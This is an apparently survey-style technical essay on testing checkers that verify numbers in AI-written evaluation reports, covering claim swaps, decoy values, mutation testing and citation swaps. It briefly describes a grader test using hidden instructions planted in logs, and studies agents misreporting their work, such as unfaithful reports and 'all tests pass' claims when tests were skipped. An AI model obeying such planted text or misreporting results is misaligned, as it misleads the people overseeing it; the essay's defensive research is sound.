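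The test changes a number in six ways. Writing it in words, rounding it or replacing it with a range can either keep a true claim true or make it false. Replacing it with a random number, adding a minus sign or masking it (covering the digits with "#") always makes a true claim count as false. None of the changes makes a false claim true, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting one number might not be enough.

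These are the results for three of the models on true claims, with no worked examples in the instructions:

| Change | Example | Right verdict | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | True | 85.4% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| In words | 12 → twelve | True | 93.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| Rounded | $1,025 → about $1,000 | True | 81.2% | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Range | 25% → between 20% and 30% | True | 79.8% | 73.4% | 43.9% |
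| Wrong, in words | 12 → fifteen | False | 56.8% | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| Wrong, rounded | $1,025 → about $1,200 | False | 68.2% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Wrong range | 25% → between 30% and 40% | False | 75.0% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Random number | 100,000 → 423,823 | False | 78.9% | 89.2% | 96.7% |
| Minus sign | 4% → −4% | False | 25.5% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| Masked | 100,000 → ###### | False | 11.3% | 19.7% | 25.8% |

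(Percentages are the share of verdicts that were right. The Gemini column is for the version with extended reasoning switched off.)

Random replacement, the obvious way to make a claim swap, is among the easiest changes to catch. The table also shows why a test needs harmless rewrites. Gemini did best of the three on wrong ranges, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones, so its average over the two is the lowest, at 68.5%. GPT-5 has the highest, at 82.7%. Aarnes and Setty call it surprising that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did best on the harmless changes. It probably did so because it tends to label claims true, since it also accepted far more of the wrong numbers than the other two.

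The study reports robustness as the change in accuracy from the unaltered claims. For the harmful changes, this is the share of wrong claims rejected minus the share of correct claims accepted. A checker that leans towards "false" would show a gain on this measure however well it reads numbers, so GPT-5's apparent 13-point improvement when a random number replaces the right one may only reflect such a leaning. It is safer to look at the two rates separately.

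Masking causes the biggest drops, of 54 to 77 points with no worked examples and as much as 83 points for Llama 3.3-70B with two. The largest drop for leading commercial models is given as 62% in the abstract, but in the results table, GPT-4o falls by 72.9 points with two examples and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 62.1. It's also debatable whether a masked claim is false. "Model A passed ### of 500 tasks" contains no wrong number, and a good checker would answer that it can't tell, which wasn't an option.

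How models handle minus signs is more worrying for evaluation reports, although only 51 claims tested it. Models often treated the sign as a typing error and ignored it. If A's lead over B changes from 3.2 to −2.0 points, the minus sign shows that A lost. Models could also accept differences in size that were too large. One model treated the difference between $330,000 in the claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor. A checker for evaluation results should use an explicit rounding rule instead of its own judgment of what counts as close.

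Showing models examples of altered claims helped them catch errors but also made them reject more true claims. With extended reasoning on, the examples raised the share of misplaced minus signs Gemini caught from 58.8% to 88.2%, but lowered the share of unaltered true claims it accepted from 71.5% to 63.1%.

### Only the affected claims should fail

A real report contains many claims, and an error in one shouldn't change the verdict on the others. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published scientific results, tests whether its grading program meets this requirement. The benchmark has 93 tasks and 3,168 separately scored requirements. The grader reruns each agent's code from scratch and scores only the results of that rerun.

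To test the grader, the developers pair valid submissions with damaged ones. They corrupt one input, one metric or one panel of a figure, and check that only the requirements that depend on it lose credit. Other damaged submissions contain an incomplete log, or one experiment's output copied under another's name. Some contain hidden instructions to the grader in a log or a report, and the grader should ignore those instructions. The valid submissions include files in a different but permitted format, which the grader should accept. The paper is a good model for designing a test, but it doesn't give pass rates, so it doesn't show how well such graders perform.

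The same design works for a written report. Suppose a report on A and B makes four claims: A passed 357 tasks, B passed 341, A led by 3.2 points, and the run took place in March. If the tester changes A's count in the report to 331, the record still supports the other three claims, so the checker should reject only the changed one. If the tester instead changes 357 to 331 in the record and leaves the report as it was, the checker should reject both A's count and the lead, which depends on that count. A checker that rejects the whole report after finding one mistake would fail the first test. One that compares numbers without calculating the lead would fail the second.

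### Planted errors and natural ones

A checker can do well on planted errors and badly on the errors that models make. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that turns questions into database queries and then decides whether to show or withhold the answer. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Four kinds had a fixed rule to catch them, and the system withheld every answer containing them. For the other four kinds, which depended on a language model's judgement, it withheld 70% to 90%. It withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

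Even the figures for planted errors are generous. The system had already withheld about a third to two-fifths of the same answers before anyone damaged them. If it rejects a share $c$ of the unchanged claims and a share $r$ of the corrupted ones, and never accepts a corrupted claim whose original it rejected, then the share of previously accepted claims that it rejects because of the error is

$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

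With $r$ at 82% and $c$ at 40%, for example, this is 70%. The comparison is also unflattering for the natural errors. A system that withholds 43.7% of its wrong answers and something like a third of its right ones is hardly telling them apart. (The two groups may have contained different kinds of questions, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The planted errors were more realistic than most. When an error changed the query, the researchers ran the changed query and had the model write its answer from the new results, so the answer was consistent with the error. An evaluation tester could do the same by computing A's pass rate on only the first 400 tasks and reporting it as the rate for all 500. This produces the kind of wrong number that a faulty script would, without a contradiction that reveals the error.

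*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* found that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on 147 errors that newspapers had later corrected than on artificial word replacements. The researchers suggest that real corrections often depend on background knowledge that the text leaves out.

One reason for the gap is that testers plant the errors they have thought of, and developers write rules for those same errors. Even within one test, results depend on the type of error. Delcourt and colleagues made 547 damaged diagrams in 11 ways, and their models caught 82.4% of the defects overall. The models caught 97.8% of the properties taken from an unrelated subject, 77.2% of those that were plausible but unjustified, and 62.3% of the cases where a property was missing. A tester who used only the first kind would have reported a nearly perfect checker. A random number in a claim is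 much like a property from an unrelated subject, because it has no connection with the record.

Planted errors can still help a tester choose between checkers. Delcourt and colleagues ranked six combinations of model and instructions by how many planted defects each caught, and separately by the share of its complaints that experts found valid. The two rankings agreed on the order of 11 of the 15 possible pairs. This agreement is moderate and comes from a small sample, and the experts' share is based on only ten diagrams.

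Natural errors make a better final test, but someone has to label them, and careless labeling can reverse the result. In *AtomCite*, automatic labels made a program that rejected nearly half the supported claims look better than one that examined the page image. Many supported claims were mislabeled as errors, so the first program's false alarms counted as successes. The ranking reversed after two people checked the labels without seeing any program's output.

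### The same checker on a different mix of errors

A checker's sensitivity depends on which errors it meets. If $w_k$ is the share of errors that belong to kind $k$, and $s_k$ is the share of that kind that the checker catches, its overall sensitivity is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted wrong values in datasets compiled from scientific papers and showed how much $s_k$ can vary. Its combined detector caught every unit or scale error but only 78% of copied errors, so it would score lower on a test with a larger share of copied errors.

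The simplest checker for numbers in research reports searches the record for the claimed value and accepts the claim if the value is there. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this check accepts 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers.

As an illustration, take a checker that catches 95% of values absent from the record and 10% of misattributed ones. These two rates are invented, though the second is in line with that finding. In the hand-labelled sample from *Into the Unknown*, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. On that mix, the checker would catch

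$$0.19 \times 0.95 + 0.81 \times 0.10 \approx 0.26$$

or 26% of the errors. A tester who planted only random values would have announced 95%.

Under the same formula, catching every absent value would raise the total by one point, to 27%, while catching half of the misattributed numbers would raise it to 59%. A tester should therefore publish the sensitivity for each kind of error, so that readers can calculate the total for the mix of errors they expect. Testing for misattributed numbers also requires its own swaps, such as decoy values and citation swaps.

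### How many alarms are right

Someone who uses a checker wants to know its precision, the share of its alarms that are right. This depends on how many of the claims are wrong in the first place. If that share, the base rate, is $b$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{sensitivity}}{b \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - b)(1 - \text{specificity})}$$

Claim-swap tests usually contain as many wrong claims as right ones, because each original has one corrupted copy. Real reports don't. The table shows what happens with 1,000 claims and a specificity of 95%, for a sensitivity of 95% (the checker above, as tested on random values) and of 26% (the same checker on the realistic mix):

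| Wrong claims in 1,000 | Right alarms, sensitivity 95% | Right alarms, sensitivity 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 of 500 (95%) | 130 of 155 (84%) |
| 100 | 95 of 140 (68%) | 26 of 71 (37%) |
| 20 | 19 of 68 (28%) | 5 of 54 (10%) |

The claims that pass aren't much more reliable either. With 100 wrong claims and a sensitivity of 26%, the checker accepts 929 claims, and 74 of them are wrong. The error rate is 10% among all claims and 8% among the accepted ones.

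FactCC's base rate changed in this way between training and testing. About half of its training examples were incorrect, but *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) reports 62 inconsistent and 441 consistent examples in its test set, a base rate of 12%. FactCC's F1 there was 0.51. If that F1 is for the inconsistent examples, it and the balanced accuracy would be consistent with FactCC correctly flagging 36 of the 62 and wrongly flagging 43 consistent examples. Only 46% of its flags would then have been correct, compared with 86% on an evenly split test with the same sensitivity and specificity.

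This problem gets worse as models make fewer errors. In the study of coding agents' work reports by Yang and colleagues, about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful and 90.9% of FaithDetector's alarms were right. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful claims. If agents improved until only one claim in 50 was unfaithful, and the detector stayed the same, about 45% of its alarms would be right. Predicting how well a checker will do on a new model's reports therefore requires a rough idea of how often that model is wrong.

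### Switching off the checker's own rules

Many checkers are programs with a list of reasons to reject a claim. A few lines of code check for each reason, and the developers' tests may miss a bug in those lines.

Software engineers find such gaps with mutation testing. They make a small deliberate change to a program and run its tests. If a test fails, the tests are sensitive to that part of the program. If they all pass, the change has "survived", and none of the tests depend on the code that changed. A claim swap applies this idea to the checker's input. Mutation testing of the checker itself means disabling one rejection rule, running all the tests, restoring the rule and moving on to the next.

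Suppose a checker rejects a claim if its count differs from the record, and also if its count and percentage don't agree. The record shows that Model A passed 357 of 500 tasks, and the developers' tests include one corrupted claim, "Model A passed 331 of 500 tasks (71.4%)". This claim breaks both rules, so when a tester disables either rule, the other still rejects the claim and every test passes. The tests would therefore miss a fault in either one. The developers can fix this by adding a claim that only the first rule can catch, "331 of 500 tasks (66.2%)", and another that only the second can catch, "357 of 500 tasks (66.2%)".

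In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) describes a program he wrote to check packages of evaluation evidence. He found that he could delete 75 of its 112 rejection rules, one at a time, without any test failing. This is one program, measured by its own author, so the two-thirds figure can't be generalized to other checkers. Those 75 rules may work perfectly or duplicate other rules, but the tests give no evidence that they work.

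Passing every such test wouldn't prove that the checker has all the rules it needs, because the tests only disable rules that already exist. If a checker never compares the model named in a claim with the model named in the record, disabling its existing rules won't reveal the omission, but changing a claim to give model A's score to model B will. A study of ordinary software by Just and colleagues, cited by Hill, gives some idea of the limits. Of 357 real faults in five programs, 73% had a counterpart among the common mutations and 17% had none.

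## Real numbers attached to the wrong result

*MetaRigor* (2026), a paper on having AI agents combine the results of medical trials, describes an agent that reported deaths in hospital as deaths within 90 days. The agent had to extract the number of deaths within 90 days from SELECT2, a clinical trial of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes the blood clot behind a stroke. The trial report gives these as 68 of 177 patients with thrombectomy and 71 of 171 without. The agent instead took the deaths in hospital, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174, and used them in its statistics.

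Both sets of counts are in the trial report, so a search for the agent's numbers would find them. The comparison between treatments also looks normal, because in both sets the risk of death with thrombectomy is about 0.93 times the risk without it. But the death rate falls from 38% to 24% with thrombectomy and from 42% to 25% without it.

The same mistake can happen within a single table. In an example in *ProReviewer* (2026), a paper on an agent that reviews scientific manuscripts, the agent recorded 0.5251 in its notes as the result for the 70%/70% setting. That number is from the 90%/90% row, and the correct value for 70%/70% is 0.5336. The agent was comparing the result with 0.7023, so its conclusion would have been the same with the correct value, and it left the number out of its final review.

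A value is *present* if it occurs somewhere in the record. Its *provenance* is the result it came from. A checker that tests only for presence will miss both of these errors.

### Why finding the number proves little

A checker that only searched the files for a value accepted 87% to 95% of the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had labelled unsupported. They also tested it without labels, using *decoy values*, which are nearby wrong values that the checker scores in the same way as the real ones. They raised each of 1,351 numbers from the agents' papers by seven units in its last decimal place, so that 0.4583 would become 0.4590. The same search accepted 88% of these decoys.

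A large record makes such matches almost inevitable. Suppose the files contain $M$ values spread at random over the 10,000 four-decimal numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that any given number is among them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^M$$

With 20,000 recorded values, the chance that a wrong number matches at least one of them is 86%. For percentages with one decimal place, 2,000 values give the same chance. An agent that logs several measurements at every training step will soon record that many. Real scores also cluster, which makes a plausible wrong value even more likely to match one.

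### Scoring the words around a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' full checker also compares the words around a claim with the description of each matching result. It doesn't use a language model, so the same files always produce the same verdicts.

The checker first searches the paper's LaTeX source code for every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It stores the surrounding 160 characters with each number in running text, and the row label, column header and caption with each number in a table.

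It then lists every number in the result files, again with a description. In a structured data file, the description is the chain of names that leads to the value. In a spreadsheet-style file, it is the column header and the first few fields of the row, and in a log, the whole line. The checker sets aside bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers and tables with more than 200 rows, because reported results rarely come straight from raw data.

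For each claim, the checker finds the entries that match under the rounding rule and scores how well each one fits the claim's context. If $C$ is the set of words around the claim and $E$ is the set of words describing the entry, including its file name, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator counts the words that $C$ and $E$ share, and $|C \cup E|$ counts the different words in the two sets combined. If a claim has nine words of context and an entry has a four-word description, and they share three words, the score is $3/(\sqrt{10} \times 3)$, or 0.32. If the description had 40 words but still shared only three, the score would fall to 0.15. This prevents a long, generic log line from matching everything.

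A claim gets the score of its best entry, and it needs at least 0.12 to pass. It must also beat ten decoys, which keep the claim's words but move its value up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. If $t$ decoys score at least as high as the real value, the claim's p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + t}{1 + 10}$$

With no such decoys, $p$ is 0.09, and with one it is 0.18. The limit is 0.1, so a single decoy that does as well as the real value is enough to stop certification. The two tests lead to three verdicts:

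| Verdict | What the checker found |
|---|---|
| Certified | A matching entry scores at least 0.12, and the claim beats all ten decoys |
| Unattributed | At least one entry matches, but the claim fails one or both tests |
| Untraced | No entry outside the bulk data matches |

Two claims show the difference. In the first, a paper reports that an entropy (here, a measure of how strongly two halves of a physical system are linked) rises to 0.8749 bits. Two recorded entries match this number, and the better match is named "half_chain_entropy_bits" and has the value 0.87487. It scores 0.38 and no decoy scores as well, so the checker certifies the claim.

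The other paper gives 0.1000 as the result for one of its methods. A search for that value finds 24 matching entries. The best match is a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the checker leaves the claim unattributed. A human labeler also judged the number to be misattributed. However, one more shared word would probably have raised the score past the threshold.

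### What each part of the checker catches

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both thresholds before anyone labelled a claim, so they couldn't tune the thresholds to the labels. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were supported, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%. On papers set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified claims were supported.

It certified 78 of the 158 supported claims in the sample, a recall of about half. Recall falls to about one third after the sampling correction.

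They also added the checker's parts one at a time:

| Rule | Supported claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| Ignore bulk data | 158 | 48 | 71.7% |
| Add the word score | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| Add the ten decoys | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

The word score is the main check against misattribution. It removes 40 of the 48 remaining unsupported claims, but also 63 supported ones. The decoy test guards against coincidence, where a wrong value happens to match an entry with a suitable description. On the labelled sample, it removes 17 supported claims and catches only one more error, but that sample has only six numbers that are missing from the files. The last column shows the benefit better, because without the decoy test the checker would certify almost a fifth of values that are wrong by construction.

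A tester could reasonably use the word score alone if they expect only misattribution, but should keep the decoys if they also need to catch invented numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried replacing the word score with sentence embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. This made the checker worse. With the threshold tuned to match the original checker's precision, the new version certified 21 of the 129 claims in the comparison, while the original certified 57. Such methods are poorly suited to the names in result files. An entry ending in "mean" and one ending in "std" describe closely related things, but a report that confuses them is wrong.

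### A language model with the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a checker, giving it what the human annotators had seen: the labelling guide, the passage around each number, and the three best-matching entries. It accepted 95% of the supported claims, far more than their own checker did.

However, it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. It accepted none of the six numbers that were missing from the files, so all of its false acceptances were real numbers attached to the wrong result. Their checker accepted seven of the 53 unsupported claims.

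About nine in ten of the claims each method accepted were supported, so the language model looks like the better choice in this sample, where only a quarter of the claims were unsupported. If half the claims in a report were unsupported, and each method still accepted supported and unsupported claims at the same rates, 73% of the claims the language model accepted would be supported, compared with 79% for the checker.

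The checker and the language model make different mistakes, so they work well together. Of the 129 comparison claims, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported. When only the language model accepted a claim, it was right 80% of the time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest letting the checker certify the claims it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review.

### "Not certified" does not mean false

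The checker did not certify 126 of the labelled claims, but 80 of those were supported. Treating "not certified" as "false" would wrongly reject those 80 to catch 46 real errors.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 supported claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. Context words that don't appear in the entry lower the score. The claim in the earlier example had nine words of context and scored 0.32. If it had 25 words and still shared only three with the entry, it would score 0.118 and fail. In six other cases, the claim came from a dense grid of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well. In the remaining 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one.

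A program that removes numbers for lack of evidence can damage a correct report. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research agent with a gate that blanks out any table number it can't trace to a measurement. A bug in how the gate read commas turned 13,365,000 into "13,---,000", and the gate wrongly blanked 24 such values in one paper before the developers fixed it. Even when the gate worked as intended, it could leave a paper inconsistent, because it blanked numbers in the table but not in the text. In one paper, a standard deviation of 0.0002 stayed in a sentence after the gate had removed it from the table.

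The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. They argue that this gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, not how easy the files are to read, because the checker certified 50% of Sol's supported claims in the labelled sample and 49% of all the other agents'.

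That argument is weak because the sample took about 40% of its claims from the certified ones, which pushes this figure towards the same value for every agent. The checker also certified 63% of Sol's numbers, and about nine in ten of those certifications were correct, so it must have found well over half of Sol's supported claims, compared with about a third across all agents. It probably finds Sol's numbers more easily, and part of the gap may come from clearer file names and descriptions.

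Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case. Of the values in its papers, 99% occur somewhere in its result files, but the checker certified only 14%. The official judge rated it highly, perhaps because the judge had only two or three criteria per paper for whether numbers could be traced and so mainly checked the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified claims. Some were supported but were in sentences crowded with numbers, and others were values that the agent had computed while writing and never saved. Fourteen claims are too few to tell which explanation is more common.

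### Moving the citation to another cell with the same number

A claim is much easier to check when it cites a particular cell instead of a whole folder of results. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) studied 192 calculations that GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, had made from company financial reports. Each calculation came with citations for its numbers. The citations supported 153 calculations and failed to support 37, and two cases were unclear.

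One simple rule accepted a calculation only if each number was at the exact place cited for it and the units matched. It accepted 151 of the 153 supported calculations and only two of the 37 unsupported ones, or about one in 20. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, which used different data, searching all the files let through around nine in ten unsupported claims.

That rule fails when the wrong cell happens to contain the right number. Citation swaps test for this error. Xu and colleagues tried them on Jev, a model that returns the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. They asked it whether the cited evidence supported the numbers in a calculation, and counted a probability of at least 0.8 as acceptance.

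One question was about Intel's cumulative return relative to a technology index in 2010. The answer is 157 divided by 191, or 0.82. The index stood at 191 in both 2010 and 2011, so the researchers could make the citation wrong by moving it from the 2010 column to the 2011 column, without changing the number, the arithmetic or the answer.

A citation can also move to a different table cell and still be correct. In another report, a company bought back 102,400 shares in December 2012. The table lists this number twice, as total shares purchased and as shares purchased under a publicly announced programme. According to a note, all the purchases were part of that programme, so either cell supports the claim. Pairs like this serve as controls, as harmless rewrites do in a claim swap.

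In the first set of swaps, six moved citations were clearly wrong and six were equivalent to the originals. (Three more were too ambiguous to classify.) Jev gave these verdicts:

| Moved citation | Accepted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Equivalent | 4 | 2 |

At this cutoff, Jev was no more likely to accept an equivalent citation than a wrong one. It had, however, separated supported from unsupported calculations very well on the 190 with clear labels, with an AUROC (the chance that a supported calculation gets a higher probability than an unsupported one) of 0.986. But looking for the number in the cited cell could also catch most of those unsupported calculations, so the high score is weak evidence that Jev can tell one year from another.

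The Intel swap was one of the four wrong citations that passed, all of which changed only the column. Jev's input already included the whole table with its headings. When the researchers also repeated the column heading next to each citation, Jev withheld all four, with average probabilities between 0.115 and 0.620. The average for the two equivalent citations in that test also fell below the cutoff, but only to 0.785.

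Twelve pairs are very few, and the six wrong citations come from only five questions. The labels are another weakness, because they came from what the paper calls "assistant review", which it distinguishes from the human labels in a later test.

Xu and colleagues then built 36 new pairs from pages they hadn't used before. A reviewer who wasn't an author and reported not having seen Jev's answers labelled all of them. In 15 pairs only the original citation supported the claim, in 19 both did, and in two neither did. The reviewer disagreed with the assistant's labels on eight of the 36 pairs. If the assistant was wrong as often in the first set, two or three of those 12 labels would change.

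The new results look quite different:

| | Original display | With column heading repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation accepted (15 pairs) | 2 | 0 |
| Correct original withheld (same 15 pairs) | 5 | 6 |
| Correct original accepted and wrong citation withheld (same 15 pairs) | 8 | 9 |
| Supported citations withheld, all pairs (53 citations) | 25 | 24 |

Jev now rejected most of the wrong citations, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. One likely reason for the change is that only six of the 36 new swaps moved the citation within the same row, compared with seven of the 15 in the first set. Moving a citation to another row changes the surrounding text and numbers, which seems to lower Jev's probabilities whether or not the new citation is wrong.

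The extra headings helped by only one pair out of 15, and that gain disappears without a disputed case about shares issued and shares outstanding. The cutoff also matters, since 16 of the 25 correct citations that Jev withheld had a probability of at least 0.5.

The follow-up is therefore better evidence that Jev is too strict at a cutoff of 0.8 than that it misses wrong citations. It also can't show how common wrong citations are, because the researchers made them on purpose. Few of GPT-4.1-mini's own mistakes seem to have been citations to the wrong cell with the same number. This mistake may be more common in evaluation records, where several runs often have the same score.

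### Changing every equal number, or only one result

Citation swaps test a checker, but testing whether the writer used the right result requires a source swap. The outcome of a source swap depends on which cells the tester changes.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value everywhere it occurred in a set of retrieved passages and asked the question again. Six open models with up to 14.8 billion parameters gave the old value from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified. The replacement had to include the passages' titles, because leaving them unchanged in an early version roughly doubled the measured rates.

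Replacing every copy is the right design for separating memory from reading. It can't show which part of the record the model read. Suppose model A attempts the same 500 tasks twice and gets the same score both times:

| Model A | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| With tools | 71.4% |
| Without tools | 71.4% |

The report states that A passed 71.4% of the tasks with tools. The recorded results support the claim, but the writer may have read the wrong row, which happened to contain the same number. If the tester changes both cells to 66.2%, the new report will give 66.2% whichever row the writer used, so the test won't show whether the writer read the right one.

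Now suppose the tester changes only the cell that the claim should describe. A writer that reads the correct row reports 66.2%, and one that reads the other row still reports 71.4%. That reveals the problem, but a writer that remembered 71.4% would give the same answer. Giving each row its own new value separates the two explanations:

| With tools | Without tools | Writer reads correct row | Writer reads other row | Writer uses memory | Writer takes the higher score |
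|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| 66.2% | 71.4% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 66.2% | 74.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| 74.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 74.8% |

The last column covers a writer that may look for the best score instead of a particular row. This writer appears to read the no-tools row in the fourth line and appears correct in the fifth. Only the two lines together distinguish all four writers, so the tester should run the swap in both directions.

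Ties like this are common in small evaluations. If two runs each have a 70% chance of passing any given task, they will get the same score about 14% of the time on 20 tasks and 3% on 500. A table with ten rows has 45 pairs, so some are likely to tie even with 500 tasks.

When the two rows differ, a swap is often unnecessary. If A scored 68.2% without tools and the report gave that figure for the run with tools, comparing the claim with the correct row would reveal the error. A tester who instead replaced every 68.2% with 63.0% would see the claim change to 63.0% and wrongly count it as a success. Changing only the score with tools would leave the claim at 68.2%, which shows that the figure came from somewhere else.

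The database paper *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) distinguishes dependency from where-provenance. It calls two inputs "equal except at c" when they are the same everywhere but in the part labelled c. An output depends on c if changing only that part can change the output. Where-provenance identifies the place in the input that a value was copied from. One way to track it is to mark each part of the input with a colour and let the colours travel with the values. A language model won't carry colours into its report, but a distinct number in each row of the input can show which row a reported number was copied from.

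Dependence is the broader idea. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, an average depends on both the numbers and the identifiers that link the tables, because changing an identifier would bring different rows into the average. A score in a report similarly depends on its row label. A writer could read the right cell but misreport the result because the label is wrong, so some swaps should exchange the labels without moving the numbers.

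### Copies of the same result

Changing one cell works only if no other copy of the result remains, and the same result is often recorded in several places.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined how often this happens in long documents such as company reports and research papers. In their main test sample, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the place the benchmark listed as its source. Across both of their samples, the share was 54% for questions about financial reports. They then covered the listed place and asked the questions again. Of the correct answers to questions where another copy of the fact was available, 41% to 56%, depending on the model, stayed correct but were no longer correct once every known copy was covered.

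Surviving the first test doesn't mean that the model ignored the document. Yuan and colleagues also point out that covering up copies can't show which copy the model read, however many combinations a tester tries. Replacing each copy with a different value could show this, but the record would then contradict itself. A report on an evaluation usually doesn't need this information, because if two cells record the same result, either one supports the claim.

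The tester therefore changes a result wherever it appears, rather than a single cell or every matching number. For example, the tester changes every copy of A's score with tools but leaves A's score without tools alone, even though the two numbers are identical. A text search can't tell the two scores apart. When Yuan and colleagues covered every place where a fact's key words or digits occurred, they covered three times as much of the page as when they covered only the verified copies.

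People can tell which cells in a table affect an answer, but it takes work. In *FREB-TQA*, Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) had people change one or two cells in tables so that the answer to a question changed, and then make another edit that left the answer the same. In a table of votes, raising one candidate's count from 4 to 361 changed who had the fewest votes, but raising another's from 15 to 1,500 did not. Two other people then answered questions about a sample of the edited tables and got 92.5% and 93.5% right, so most of the edits worked as intended. Edits that shouldn't change the answer can also be used to test reports. If changing model A's score without tools alters the claim about model A with tools, the writer has used the wrong row or mixed the two up.

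### The price of writing the report again

Every change to the record requires a new report. If a report has 40 numbers and the tester wants ten new reports for each change, changing one result at a time would take 400 reports, plus ten from the unchanged record. Removing different combinations of sources to see which ones matter also takes a lot of compute. One such method, *ContextCite* (2024), uses 32 times as much as producing the original answer.

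Giving all 40 results distinct new values at once would require far fewer reports than changing them one at a time. The tester would need ten reports from that record, ten from a version with the values exchanged, and ten from the original. However, changing everything can reverse rankings and alter the report's conclusions, so the writer might leave some numbers out. A reasonable compromise is to change many results together first, then repeat the test one result at a time for the claims that were wrong.

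If an agent spent days on its experiments, the tester can keep the result files and repeat only the writing. This still requires the same model, instructions and files, which a reader of the finished report may not have. Swapping citations requires none of these, because the tester leaves the report's numbers unchanged and only runs the checker again. Xu and colleagues paid about two and a half cents for the 292 calls to Jev in their follow-up.

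If the model reads the wrong row in three of ten new reports, it has a habit of confusing the two rows, but that also doesn't prove that it did so in the report already published. When the two rows are tied, the published sentence is correct whichever row it came from. The test shows how likely the model is to get the next report wrong when the scores differ.

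## Test counts, compute figures, dates and calculated values

Most of the swaps so far changed a percentage with a decimal place. Few other results share such a number, and the record usually gives it directly, so it's easy to trace from the record to a report. Test counts, compute estimates, dates and calculated values are harder to change and to score.

### Small whole numbers

Small whole numbers match by chance even more easily than decimals do. If a test log contains 300 whole numbers spread evenly between 0 and 99, including line numbers, timings and counts, any given number in that range has a 95% chance of appearing. A search for "42" will therefore nearly always succeed, whether 42 is the number of tests or the line on which one of them starts. Decoys such as 40 and 44 don't help, because they are just as likely to be in the log. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built for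 agent papers excludes whole numbers because most of them are counts, indices or years.

A tester who cares about test counts has to include them, but can search less of the record. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (July 2026) checked the figures in language models' answers to financial questions against company filings. A typical filing contained 1,270 different numbers, and the page cited as evidence contained 69. Searching only the cited page for the model's figure flagged 57.4% of the wrong answers, while searching the whole filing flagged 3.6%.

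For a test count, the search can be even narrower, covering only the summary line at the end of the test run. That line has perhaps five numbers, so by the same reasoning, a wrong two-digit count would match one of them about 5% of the time. The line also labels its numbers, so a checker can tell "3 skipped" from "3 failed".

Source swaps need a similar precaution. If nearly every two-digit number already occurs somewhere in the log, a single swap from 42 to 57 proves little. Swapping the same count several times is more convincing, because a writer is unlikely to match the summary line by accident as it changes to 57, then 38, then 61.

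### Tests that passed, failed or never ran

A test program collects the tests it can find, runs them, and sorts the results into passes and failures. It skips some tests, for instance because they need a graphics card that the machine lacks. It may also rerun a failed test to see whether the failure was a fluke.

Suppose an agent reports that "all 42 tests pass", and the log shows 39 passed and 3 skipped. Nothing failed, but three tests never ran, so the log doesn't support the claim. A strict rule is that "all $N$ tests pass" needs $N$ tests collected and $N$ passed in the same run, with no change to the code since. Here is how three claims fare against four logs of 42 tests:

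| Log | "All 42 tests pass" | "No test failed" | "39 tests passed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 passed | Supported | Supported | Not supported |
| 39 passed, 3 skipped | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| 39 passed, 3 failed | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |
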